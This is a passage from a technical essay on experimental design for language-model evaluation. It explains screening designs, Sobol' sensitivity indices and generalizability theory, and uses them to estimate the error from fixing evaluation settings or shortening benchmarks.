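Plackett–Burman designs use few runs to estimate main effects alone. They need N runs for N − 1 variables, where N is a multiple of four, according to *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026). The 12-run version handles 11 variables, for which a regular fraction would need 16 runs.

Its confounding is harder to resolve. Each two-variable interaction biases the main-effect estimates of all nine other variables by one third of its size. An interaction of 6 points would shift each of those nine estimates up or down by 2 points. In the 16-run regular fraction, the same interaction would shift at most one main-effect estimate, but by the full 6 points.

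The advantage of partial confounding is that an analyst can sometimes recover interactions afterwards. *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (2008) describes a procedure that first identifies a few important main effects and then looks for interactions. According to *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (2018), if no more than four variables in the 12-run design have effects distinguishable from noise, the analyst can ignore the rest and still recover essentially all the important information about those four.

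Two-level designs also miss curved effects. If accuracy peaks at a middle temperature, the low and high settings may give the same accuracy. Definitive screening designs add a middle level and take about 2k + 1 runs for k variables. They keep main effects separate from two-variable interactions, although the interactions remain partly confounded with each other.

A supersaturated design has too few runs to estimate even the main effects separately. One way to build a design for ten variables is to take the 12-run Plackett–Burman table, keep the six runs in which the eleventh variable is at +, and delete that variable's column. At least one main effect is mixed with others, so the analyst has to assume that only a few variables matter and search for a short list that explains the scores. A common tool for this search is the lasso, a regression that shrinks weak effects to exactly zero.

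*Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (Han, Mylona and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that spreads the runs over several rounds. After each round, it discards weak variables, fixes the strongest at their better levels and designs new runs for the rest. In one simulation with 80 variables, of which five mattered, the procedure found all five in three rounds of 40, 7 and 2 runs. A lasso applied to a single batch of runs typically selected about 19 variables. The simulation had only main effects, and the default version of the procedure fails when interactions dominate.

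### Sequential bifurcation

Group screening changes several variables together and looks more closely only at groups that matter. Sequential bifurcation does this by repeated halving. Suppose that only variable 6 out of eight has an effect, and that the scores contain no noise:

| Run | Variables at + | Score | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 70% | |
| 2 | 1 to 8 | 78% | The group adds 8 points, so split it |
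| 3 | 1 to 4 | 70% | Variables 1 to 4 add nothing, so split 5 to 8 |
| 4 | 1 to 6 | 78% | The gain comes from 5 and 6, so split them |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 70% | Variable 6 adds all 8 points |

This method takes five runs, compared with nine for testing one variable at a time. The same method would take 12 runs for 1,024 variables, though it needs more runs when more variables affect the result, and the evaluator cannot know the number of runs in advance.

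The method requires that no variable's + level lowers the score. If variable 2 adds 5 points and variable 7 subtracts 5, runs 1 and 2 give the same score and the procedure discards all eight variables. An evaluator can safely assume that lenient scoring won't lower accuracy, but can't safely assume the same of a new prompt or judge. Interactions between variables can also distort the group effects. Adding a mirror-image run at each step, with every sign reversed, prevents two-variable interactions from doing this but requires more runs.

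Noise is another obstacle because each decision depends on the difference between two runs, which has a standard error of about 4.6 points with 200 independent items. Woods and Lewis advise repeating the runs and using a statistical test before each split, but the repeats add back many of the runs that the method saves.

### Elementary effects

Morris's method also changes one variable at a time, but from many starting points. The evaluator picks a configuration at random, changes one variable, keeps the change, moves on to the next variable, and continues until every variable has changed once. Each step gives one elementary effect, the change in the score divided by the size of the step. Categories such as judges have no natural step size, so there the evaluator can use the raw change. After r such paths, which take r(k + 1) runs, each variable has r elementary effects, summarised by three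 numbers:

- μ is their average.
- μ* is the average of their absolute sizes, ignoring signs.
- σ is their standard deviation.

Suppose four paths give changes of +6, −5, +7 and −6 points for one variable. The changes nearly cancel, so μ is only 0.5, but μ* is 6 and σ is about 7. The variable clearly matters, and its effect depends on the rest of the configuration. The method does not show which other variable is responsible, and for a variable with several levels it cannot distinguish an interaction from a curved effect.

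Morris's method works best for computer simulations that always return the same output. With 200 independent items per run, noise alone would give a variable with no effect a μ* of about 3.7 points and a σ of about 4.6. An evaluator therefore needs many more items or paths, and should compare μ* with the value expected from noise alone, not with zero. Morris used three or four paths, and later researchers have used 10 to 50.

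Woods and Lewis tested several designs on two mathematical functions with 20 inputs, where they knew which inputs mattered:

| Design | Runs | Found, out of 6 | Found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersaturated | 16 | 3, plus 2 false alarms | 6, plus 9 false alarms |
| Definitive screening | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| One at a time, from both ends | 42 | 5 or 6 | 6 or 10 |
| Elementary effects | 42 | 3 | 8 |
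| Elementary effects | 84 | 5 | 10 |

The results for starting from both ends depend on the cut-off for calling an input important, and partly on luck, since changing one term in the first function made that design miss two of the function's important inputs. The functions had no noise but contained curves and interactions. This put the supersaturated and definitive designs at a disadvantage because their analysis assumed a linear model.

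### How often few effects are large

All of these savings depend on assumptions about the effects. Factor sparsity means that only a few variables matter much. *Optimal Designs for Two-Stage Inference* (2023) describes it as roughly 20% of the variables accounting for 80% of the variation. Effect hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-variable interactions, which tend to be larger than interactions among three or more variables. Heredity means that variables with large interactions also have large main effects.

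Li (2006), in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, checked these assumptions against 46 published full factorial experiments with 113 measured outcomes, mostly from engineering. Li used Lenth's method to decide which effects were active, meaning that they stood out from the rest:

| Type of effect | Share that was active |
|---|---|
| Main effects | 41% |
| Two-variable interactions | 11% |
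| Three-variable interactions | 6.8% |
| Four-variable interactions | 2.8% |

The data support hierarchy well as a tendency, although many individual interactions were larger than the typical main effect. Support for sparsity seems weaker, since two in five main effects were active. That share may be lower in a first screen, because researchers often run a full factorial only after discarding variables that seem unimportant.

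Heredity was strong. A two-variable interaction was active 33% of the time when both of its variables had active main effects, 4.5% when one did, and 0.48% when neither did. Some methods make this tendency a strict rule. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), for example, allows an interaction only when both main effects are active, so it would miss any active interaction where only one or neither is.

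The half-fraction's estimate of 3.25 points could come from PJ, the interaction between prompt and judge, or from ETS, the interaction among the other three variables. The prompt and the judge both have large main effects, and the other three variables do not. In Li's data, interactions like PJ were active 33% of the time and those like ETS 1.2% of the time, so if either is real, it is much more likely to be PJ.

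Engineering rates probably do not carry over to language models. In the *SafetyRepro* experiments, interactions accounted for the largest share of the variation in scores. This is a good reason to prefer designs that keep main effects separate from two-variable interactions, even though Plackett–Burman and other resolution III designs need fewer runs.

### A screen followed by a confirming experiment

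*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) used the same 16-run structure to study the training of small language models. Although it doesn't study evaluation, it is a useful example of what to do after a screen. A pilot ran the 16 configurations once each, with training times of 2, 5 and 10 minutes. A confirming experiment then repeated all 16 with five random seeds each at 5 and 10 minutes, for a total of 160 runs. The outcome was prediction error in bits per byte, so a positive effect means that a variable's higher level made the model worse.

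| Variable | 2 minutes, one seed | 5 minutes, five seeds | 10 minutes, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | +0.1847 | +0.0818 | +0.0346 |
| Depth | +0.1112 | +0.0568 | +0.0180 |
| Width | +0.1109 | +0.0441 | +0.0059 |
| Learning rate | −0.0597 | −0.0165 | −0.0045 |
| Warmdown (share of training in which the learning rate falls) | +0.0448 | +0.0054 | −0.0013 |

Four variables still had statistically significant effects in the confirming experiment, but warmdown did not. Chavarro Polania concludes that warmdown's early signal did not replicate. However, the signal may have been real at 2 minutes of training, because the 2-minute screen was never repeated in full with new seeds and every effect shrank as training time increased. The reruns also do not show that warmdown is negligible, because its 95% interval at 10 minutes (−0.0052 to +0.0026) includes effects as large as the estimated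 effect of the learning rate.

A follow-up held the batch size constant and examined interactions among the other four variables. The largest interaction, between depth and width, fell from 0.0101 at 5 minutes to 0.0049 at 10 minutes. The main effect of depth fell faster, so the interaction grew from 44% to 58% of that effect. A variable's interactions may therefore matter more in a setting where its main effect is small.

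Random search did about as well at finding a good configuration. In three of five attempts, the best of 16 random draws matched or beat the best result from the pilot at 10 minutes. The best draw in each attempt combined the lower depth with the smaller batch size, the region the screen had identified. However, random search alone did not estimate how much each variable contributed.

After an hour of training, a deeper model with an intermediate width, which the two-level screen had not included, overtook the screen's best configuration. On a different computer, the screen's best configuration came last of the four tested. Evaluators therefore have reason to confirm a screen's results under the conditions of the final test, including its full token budget and actual software.

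### Screening designs for language-model evaluation

Published screening experiments on benchmark scores appear to be rare, though they are hard to count because similar designs go by other names, such as Taguchi arrays. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) is a clear example. It screens 15 optional prompt instructions, such as "Think through this step by step." Each prompt contains exactly three of them, which allows 455 combinations. *TCARD* compares nine ways of choosing 21 combinations to test, using the older model Llama 3.1 8B on 200 school maths problems from GSM8K.

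They then used each design's estimates to build one prompt from the three instructions that seemed most helpful and another from the three that seemed most harmful, and tested both on new problems. For eight of the nine designs, the "harmful" prompt lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The exception was the design whose model had fitted its own 21 runs best. Instructions to set up equations or draw a table accounted for much of the drop in accuracy.

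The "helpful" prompts were much less successful. The largest gain was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, and a randomly chosen design gained 1.1. The model already scored about 83% with no added instructions, which left little room for improvement. The experiment found large effects but could not reliably find small ones, which is consistent with the calculation for the half-fraction.

*Pimp My LLM* (2026) reduces the number of configurations without using a screening design. It samples inference settings by pairwise coverage, meaning every pair of option values appears in at least one run. The pairs need not appear equally often, so the effects are harder to separate than in a balanced factorial.

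Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, studied eight choices made in setting up an evaluation. They compared the options for each choice by averaging over combinations of the others. They rated each set-up by how steadily scores rose during training, how far above chance the scores were and how stable the ranking of models was. Using several prompts and five worked examples helped consistently, but the best question format depended on the size of the model. Four of the eight choices, including the metric and the way of averaging over tasks, apply after the model has responded, so testing more options for these takes little extra compute.

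Two variables in the half-fraction, scoring and judge, don't affect the tested model's answers. The evaluator can therefore generate answers for the eight combinations of prompt, examples and temperature, then grade each answer under all four combinations of scoring and judge. With 400 items per combination of prompt, examples and temperature, this needs 3,200 answers, as many as the half-fraction, and estimates the main effects at least as precisely. It requires twice as many judge calls, but it covers all 32 configurations, so no effects are confounded.

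## Calculating the error from fixing a variable

A screen finds the variables with large effects but does not quantify the error from fixing the rest. Sensitivity indices can quantify that error. They come from work on computer simulations, where each run takes a set of inputs and returns a number. A benchmark run similarly takes a configuration and returns a score.

### Splitting the variance of a score

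Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, writes the output as a sum of separate terms:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the overall mean, fᵢ is the main effect of variable i, fᵢⱼ is the interaction between variables i and j, and later terms are interactions among three or more variables. Each term after f₀ averages to zero over any one of its variables. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the total variance D.

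The invented table from the first section shows how this works. It had two templates and two limits on answer length, with scores of 60%, 62%, 40% and 78%. Giving the four configurations equal weight splits each score like this:

| Configuration | Score | Mean | Template | Limit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only, 256 tokens | 60 | 60 | +1 | −10 | +9 |
| Letter only, 4,096 tokens | 62 | 60 | +1 | +10 | −9 |
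| Step by step, 256 tokens | 40 | 60 | −1 | −10 | −9 |
| Step by step, 4,096 tokens | 78 | 60 | −1 | +10 | +9 |

The variances of the last three columns are 1, 100 and 81, so D is 182 and the standard deviation of the scores is 13.5 points. A variable's first-order index, S, is the variance of its main effect divided by D. Its total index, T, also includes the variance of every interaction involving that variable in the numerator.

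| Variable | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 1/182 = 0.5% | (1 + 81)/182 = 45% |
| Limit | 100/182 = 55% | (100 + 81)/182 = 99% |

The total indices add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

A variable's first-order index is the average share of the variance that would disappear if we could fix that variable, and its total index is the average share that would remain if we knew the levels of all the other variables (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022, *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*). *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a software package, explains that analysts use the first-order index to rank variables by importance and the total index to decide which ones to fix.

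The template's first-order index is only 0.5%, but 45% of the variance involves the template, nearly all of it through the interaction. A near-zero first-order index therefore doesn't justify fixing a variable. A total index of zero is a much safer reason to fix it, because every term containing the variable is then zero, so changing the variable doesn't change the score in any configuration.

That guarantee covers only the levels used in the calculation. An index for temperatures between 0 and 0.7 doesn't apply to temperature 1. The variables must also vary independently, which evaluation variables don't always do. In *SafetyRepro*, for instance, scoring by probability involves no sampling, so it can't be combined with different temperatures.

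### The error in individual configurations

Suppose an evaluator fixes a group of variables z at the level z₀ and lets the remaining variables y vary. The scores at z₀ then have to stand in for the scores at every other level of z. The loss is the average squared error, as a share of the total variance:

δ(z₀) = average of [f(y, z) − f(y, z₀)]² / D

Sobol', Tarantola and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis*, proved that if z₀ is a random level, the expected loss is exactly twice the total index of z. The proof is short. First, collect the terms of the decomposition into those that involve only y, only z, or both:

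f(y, z) = f₀ + g₁(y) + g₂(z) + g₁₂(y, z)

When we subtract f(y, z₀), f₀ and g₁ cancel, which leaves

g₂(z) + g₁₂(y, z) − g₂(z₀) − g₁₂(y, z₀)

Now square this and average over y and z. All the cross-products average to zero, so

δ(z₀) = [D_z + D_yz + g₂(z₀)² + average of g₁₂(y, z₀)² over y] / D

where D_z and D_yz are the variances of g₂ and g₁₂. The first two terms, divided by D, are the total index T_z. The other two depend on the chosen level. Over random levels they average D_z and D_yz again, so the expected loss is 2T_z.

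In the example, fixing the template at "letter only" gives the right score in two configurations and errors of 20 and 16 points in the other two. The mean squared error is (0 + 0 + 400 + 256)/4 = 164, so the typical (root mean square) error is 12.8 points. The mean squared error is 90% of the total variance of 182, which is twice the template's total index of 45%. Quoting the overall mean of 60% for every configuration would give a typical error of 13.5 points, so the letter-only scores are hardly more informative. If a variable's total index is above 50%, fixing it at a random level is on average worse than quoting the mean.

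The two terms in the formula that depend on z₀ can't be negative, so the loss is at least T_z whichever level is chosen. The best level is one where the score behaves as it does on average. Averaging over z for each setting of y, instead of fixing z, makes the loss exactly T_z.

For a single random choice of level, Sobol' and colleagues give a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

δ(z₀) < (1 + 1/ε) T_z

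The bound holds because δ(z₀)/T_z − 1 is never negative and averages 1, so it can't often be much larger than 1. With ε = 0.5, the loss is below three times the total index at least half the time. The bound is loose at higher confidence. At 95% confidence it is 21 times the total index, so an index of 1% guarantees only that the loss is below 21% of the variance.

However, evaluators tend to fix a variable at a default or an extreme, such as temperature 0, rather than at a random level, and neither the average nor the bound covers that choice. *Assessing the predictive impact of factor fixing* (2022) tested a mathematical function with 21 inputs and found that the chosen default affects how many variables an analyst can fix. It also found that fixing can cause large errors even when a preliminary analysis suggests otherwise. It is safer to estimate δ for the intended level directly, by comparing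 runs at that level with runs at other levels.

We have to convert the loss to points before comparing it with a negligibility margin. The typical error from fixing z at a random level is √(2 T_z D). Keeping this error to 2 points requires a total index of at most 8% if the standard deviation of the scores is 5 points, but at most 2% if it is 10. It would therefore be a mistake to use the same cut-off for the index on every benchmark.

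### The error in an average score

Many evaluators want only the average score over configurations. If they fix z at z₀ and average over y, the interaction g₁₂ averages to zero and the result is

f₀ + g₂(z₀)

The error is g₂(z₀), which has variance D_z when z₀ is chosen at random. This variance depends only on the main effect when z is a single variable, but also includes interactions among the variables in z when z is a group.

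In the example, fixing the template moves the average by only one point, as shown in the first section. The template's tiny first-order index is therefore the right one to use, as long as the evaluator keeps averaging over the limit. If the evaluator also fixes the limit at 4,096 tokens, both variables are in z, and the interaction between them no longer averages out. The reported score is then 62% or 78%.

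### The error in the gap between two models

The same argument works when the outcome is the difference between two models in the same configuration:

h(x) = f_A(x) − f_B(x)

In the gap between two models' scores, effects that the models share cancel, and D becomes the variance of the gap. This can greatly change the indices. Suppose the answer limit raises or lowers both models' scores by 5 points, the template moves model A by 1 point in one direction and model B by 1 point in the other, and there are no other effects. For either model alone, the total variance is 25 + 1 = 26, and the template's index is about 4%. For the gap, the limit's effect cancels, and the template accounts for 100% of the variance.

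An evaluator who fixes the template gets the gap wrong by 4 points in half of the configurations. Fixing the lenient answer reader from the second section causes no error in the gap, because its index for the gap was zero.

### How small errors add up

The second section allowed for the worst case, in which every small effect goes in the same direction. Independent effects partly cancel. Suppose that an evaluator leaves out nine variables, and that each independently shifts the score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Variances add, so the combined standard deviation is

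√(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5 points

If the total shift is roughly normal, it will be more than 2 points about 18% of the time. In the worst case, nine shifts of 0.5 points would add up to 4.5 points.

Interactions between variables increase the error. Nine variables form 36 pairs. If each pair has an interaction with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the interactions add as much variance as the nine main effects, and the combined standard deviation rises to 2.1 points.

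Adding more items doesn't reduce this error, because the settings stay the same for every item. If two laboratories each have their own unrecorded settings, the difference between their scores for the same model would have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points, even without interactions. Comparing two models within one laboratory involves less error, because the shifts that both models share cancel.

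### Estimating the indices

With only a few configurations, an evaluator can run them all and calculate the indices exactly. Otherwise, the standard method works as follows:

1. Draw N random configurations and list them in a table A, with one row per configuration and one column per variable. Draw another N and list them in a table B.
2. For each of the k variables, copy A and replace that variable's column with the one from B. This makes k hybrid tables.
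3. Run every row of every table. A and B take 2N runs and the hybrids take kN, for a total of N(k + 2).

Each row of A now has a partner that differs only in variable j. Half of the average squared difference between partners estimates the variance that involves j, so the total index is

T_j ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(Aᵢ) − f(Hᵢ)]² / D

where Aᵢ is row i of A and Hᵢ is the matching row of the hybrid for variable j. In the template example, a fresh draw picks the same template half the time, which gives a difference of zero. Otherwise the difference is 20 or 16 points. The average square is 164, and half of that is 82, as in the exact calculation.

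This formula is usually named after Jansen, who published it in 1999, although Lo Piano and colleagues credit a 1982 paper by Šaltenis and Dzemyda. The package by Puy and colleagues uses it by default. The runs of table B are needed only for the first-order indices, so an evaluator who wants only total indices can skip them and do N(k + 1) runs.

The table method needs far fewer runs than a naive calculation. According to *Saltelli Algorithm*, a teaching note, estimating each first-order index straight from its definition takes M² runs, where M is the sample size. With six variables and a sample size of 500, that is 1.5 million runs, compared with 4,000 for the table method. However, the six variables that Li, Wang and colleagues tested on maths problems have only 3,072 configurations in total, so running all of them takes fewer runs than sampling and leaves no sampling error in the indices.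 The table method is more useful in larger spaces. Twelve variables with four levels each have 16.8 million configurations, but at the same sample size N(k + 2) is only 7,000 runs.

Even so, 7,000 runs of 200 items each produce 1.4 million answers. That is far too many for most agent benchmarks, which is a good reason to screen the variables first.

Testing a whole group at once takes far fewer runs. To find out whether nine variables can be fixed together, the evaluator makes one hybrid table with all nine columns replaced, which takes 2N runs however many variables are in the group. Sobol' and colleagues gave an example with eight variables whose total indices were 79%, 24%, 3.4%, 1.0% and, for the last four, about 0.01% each. Fixing the fourth variable at a random level produced an average error of 2.0% of the variance. Fixing the last five together produced an error of 2.2%, so the four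 weakest added only about 0.2 percentage points.

### Noise inflates the total index

Noise is a problem here, as it is with Morris's method, because the sample of items and the random seed make paired entries in the two tables differ even when the variable has no effect.

Kouye and Mazo (2022), in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators*, give a formula for the effect of noise on first-order indices. If each run has noise variance v and the evaluator averages m independent repeats of every configuration, then in large samples the estimate approaches

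S × D / (D + v/m)

So noise shrinks first-order indices. The total index of one variable equals 1 minus the index for all the others as a group, which means that noise pushes it upwards:

estimated T → (T × D + v/m) / (D + v/m)

The distortion can be severe. With 200 independent items and 70% accuracy, v is 10.5 squared points. If the true scores of the configurations have a standard deviation of 5 points, then D is 25, and a variable with no effect will appear to have a total index of 10.5/35.5 = 30%. Averaging ten repeats with fresh items would lower this to 4%. But on a fixed budget, ten repeats would mean testing only a tenth as many configurations. Kouye and Mazo's paper is largely about finding the best balance between repeats and configurations.

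Evaluators have two remedies that take fewer resources. They can use the same items in every run, as in the paired equivalence test. If about 10% of items change result between any two configurations, the 30% falls to roughly 9%. They can also estimate the noise variance from item-level results and subtract it from both the numerator and the denominator. This removes the bias on average, but the corrected estimates are still imprecise and can be negative.

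*Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) describes another approach, which treats the seed as an extra input with its own sensitivity index. An analyst can also calculate sensitivity indices for the noise variance. This could be useful for temperature, which might make individual runs less repeatable without changing the average score.

### Calculating indices from a surrogate model

Evaluators who can't do thousands of runs can fit a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score from the configuration. Regressions and random forests are common choices. Predictions take almost no compute, so evaluators can calculate the indices from as many as they like. Functional ANOVA means splitting a function's variance in this way, and the term often refers to a decomposition of the surrogate.

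SHAP, another popular tool, explains an individual prediction by assigning each variable a share of the difference between that prediction and the average. It reveals the variables' levels one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected score, and averages these changes over all possible orders. With two independent variables, each receives its main effect plus half of the interaction. For the 78% configuration, which is 18 points above the mean, the template gets −1 + 4.5 = 3.5 points and the limit gets 10 + 4.5 = 14.5.

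Analysts often rank variables by their average absolute SHAP value, which is 4.5 points for the template and 10 for the limit. That ranking is reasonable, and it picks up the interaction that the first-order index misses. But fixing the template causes a typical error of 12.8 points, nearly three times its SHAP value, so SHAP values don't measure the error from fixing a variable.

Both tools describe the surrogate, which may be wrong. Woods and Lewis warn that leaving real terms out of a surrogate can bias the estimates of the remaining terms. Even without this bias, the missing terms can hide a variable's importance. A regression with only main effects, fitted to the four scores in the example, would estimate those effects correctly but would give the template a total index of 1/101, or about 1%, instead of the true 45%. The regression would explain only 55% of the variance, which is a warning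 sign that terms are missing.

Sensitivity indices computed from a surrogate can still be inaccurate when the surrogate fits well. According to *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019), the bound on the error in an index is proportional to the share of the standard deviation that the surrogate leaves unexplained. The bound therefore shrinks more slowly than the unexplained variance. A surrogate that explains 99% of the variance still leaves 10% of the standard deviation unexplained, because 10% is the square root of 1%.

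A surrogate that leaves out certain variables gives a more useful guarantee for deciding what to fix. Everything those variables do, including their interactions, ends up in the surrogate's prediction errors, so their joint total index can't be larger than the share of variance the surrogate fails to explain. If a surrogate without nine minor variables explains 97% of the variance, their total index is at most 3%, and fixing them at a random level produces an average error of at most 6% of the variance. The evaluator has to check the fit on new configurations in which all nine variables vary. Noise in the scores also counts as unexplained variance, which makes the bound conservative.

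### Measured losses from shortening benchmarks

Leaving out parts of a benchmark raises the same problem as fixing an evaluation variable. Researchers have directly measured the loss from leaving parts out by comparing the partial results with the full ones.

In an early study, *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) took the published results of 37 models on the 16 core "scenarios" of the HELM benchmark collection. Each scenario is made up of one or more datasets. To see how much the choice of scenarios mattered, they drew 16 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results. They did this 1,000 times, and did the same for datasets and items.

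The top two models swapped places in 22% of the draws of scenarios, or 14% when every dataset counted separately instead of as part of a scenario. Using fewer scenarios sharply reduced reliability. Cutting items reduced it much less, and a tenfold cut left the ranking nearly unchanged. A quarter of the computation was enough to keep the average rate of swaps below 5% for models two places apart, but neighbouring models often swapped even with every item included.

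The team therefore advised evaluators to cut items rather than datasets. Flash-HELM, their shortened version, first tests a new model on a small sample and adds items only if the model seems to rank highly. On seven newer models, it used up to 200 times less computation and gave similar ranks. Those models are now very old. HELM also ranks models by how often each beats the others, so adding a weak model to the list could reverse the order of two strong ones.

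Two rankings can agree closely overall and still order models with similar scores differently. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) looked for the smallest gap in full-benchmark accuracy at which a shortened benchmark ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. They tested random selection and methods for choosing informative items, using results from several hundred models.

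With ten items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method could reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart. Reliably ordering models about 2 points apart often took 250 items, and at that size random selection worked about as well as the specialised methods. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other, too close for any 25-item version to order reliably. Even with 1,000 items, most methods couldn't reliably order the 21% of pairs that were within 2 points.

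The loss also depends on whether the evaluator wants a ranking or a score, as it does when fixing a variable. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Across several ways of choosing the test agents, the best selection methods kept the rank correlation with the full benchmark between 0.90 and 0.96. Score predictions were less robust, explaining 90% of the variance when one agent at a time was held out, but 65% when the held-out agents used a scaffold that was not in the training data.

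The filter needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four, so Ndzomga excluded it from the main results.

The error for an individual system can also be much larger than the average error. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a 40-task version of an agent benchmark. Its scores differ from the full version's by 2.5 points on average, but by 11.1 points in the worst case. Scores from random subsets of the same size differ by 3.5 points on average.

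*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin et al., 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found no reduction that is safe for every benchmark. It advises using the same judges, prompts, text generation settings and agent harnesses for the short and full versions, and assessing any change to these separately. An evaluator who shortens a benchmark and switches to a cheaper judge at the same time can't tell which change affected the score.

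## Estimating variance components and predicting the precision of a cheaper design

Researchers measured the losses from shortening benchmarks by comparing short versions with full ones. An evaluator who has never run the full version has to predict the loss instead. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, offers a way to do this in two stages. The evaluator first runs a pilot in which every item is tested with every prompt and every judge scores every response, then estimates the variance components, which are the amounts of variance that come from each source. A decision study uses these estimates to predict how precise other designs would be without running them.

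### Random and fixed variables

Before estimating anything, the evaluator has to decide whether to treat each variable as random or fixed. A variable is random if its tested levels are a sample from a larger set that the result is meant to cover. Items are the usual example, since a benchmark's 500 maths problems stand in for all the similar problems it could have included. A variable is fixed if the result is only about the levels tested. There can be several of these levels, so treating a variable as fixed isn't the same as holding it at one level.

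*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats items and prompt wordings as random, and temperatures and judges as fixed. Evaluators choose judges deliberately, and a temperature is more like the dose of a drug than a draw from a population. The prompt wordings must be interchangeable, with the same task, answer format and reasoning mode, so "Reply with the letter only" and "reason step by step" would not count as draws from one population.

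This decision changes the error bar. Suppose three judges give the same model 80%, 84% and 88%. If the evaluator only wants the average verdict of these three judges, the answer is 84% and their disagreement adds no error. If the three stand in for other judges the evaluator could have used, their standard deviation of 4 points gives the average a standard error of 4/√3 ≈ 2.3 points, and grading more items does not reduce it.

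### The mixed model and the decision-study formula

A model with both random and fixed variables is called a mixed model. At a single temperature, a version of Messing's model is

Y = μ + α_i + φ_v + λ_m + (αφ)_iv + (αλ)_im + (φλ)_vm + ε

Here Y is one verdict, μ is the overall mean, and α_i, φ_v and λ_m are the effects of item i, prompt v and judge m. The terms in brackets are their interactions, and ε is everything left over. The item-by-judge term (αλ), for example, is large when a judge is unusually harsh on particular answers. Messing's full model adds temperature and its interactions, and splits ε into higher-order interactions and noise between repeated calls.

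The decision study divides each component by the number of levels that a planned design averages over. With N items, V prompts, M judges and R repeats, the variance of the average score is

σ²_α/N + σ²_φ/V + σ²_λ/M + σ²_αφ/(NV) + σ²_αλ/(NM) + σ²_φλ/(VM) + σ²_ε/(NVMR)

Suppose that a judge marks a model's answers as acceptable or not, and that the components, in squared percentage points, are 900 for items, 4 for prompts (wordings of the judge's instructions), 9 for judges, 100 for item-by-prompt, 400 for item-by-judge, 1 for prompt-by-judge and 686 for the rest. The evaluator wants a score that holds for other judges and wordings too. The "naive" standard error in this table is the usual one, which uses only the spread across items:

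| Design | Verdicts | Standard error | Naive standard error | Chance that the naive 95% interval is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 200 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 2,000 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 2,000 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 39% |
| 20,000 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 20,000 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 13% |
| 200 items, 3 prompts, 3 judges | 1,800 | 3.2 | | |

Adding items can't reduce the standard error below √(4 + 9 + 1) = 3.7 points, because every item shares the same prompt and judge. It narrows the naive interval but leaves the error from the shared prompt and judge unchanged. The three components under the square root make up less than 1% of the variance of a single verdict, but 93% of the error variance at 2,000 items.

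Messing found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three judges scored 4,676 of these matches under five prompts each. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Coverage stayed at or above 95% for intervals that included the prompt and judge components.

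Some benchmarks use even narrower intervals, based only on repeated runs of the same items. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's own intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and for the interaction between model and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16. The interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If it is independent between models, the gap between two models measured in one scaffold has a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2 = 4.9 points from the interaction alone, and adding tasks would not reduce it.

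For a ranking, effects that all the models share cancel, so the evaluator needs a different set of components. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, uses the generalizability coefficient

G = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pi/N + σ²_pr/M + σ²_pir,e/(NM))

where p is the tested model, i the item and r the judge (the "rater"). σ²_p is the real variance between models, and the other terms are the errors that can reorder them. The last one combines the three-way interaction with noise. G is 1 for a perfectly dependable ranking. With invented components of 16, 500, 4 and 900, a design with 2,000 items and one judge has a G of 0.77. One with 400 items and five judges takes the same 2,000 verdicts per model and has a G of 0.86. With a single judge, G can't rise above 16/20 = 0.80 with any number of items.

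The pilot's design limits which variance components an evaluator can estimate. With one verdict per combination, an item-by-judge interaction may be indistinguishable from noise. If a judge rejects an answer once, the evaluator can't tell whether the judge would always reject it. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore advises repeating the same combinations when the interaction matters.

### Judges in a safety benchmark

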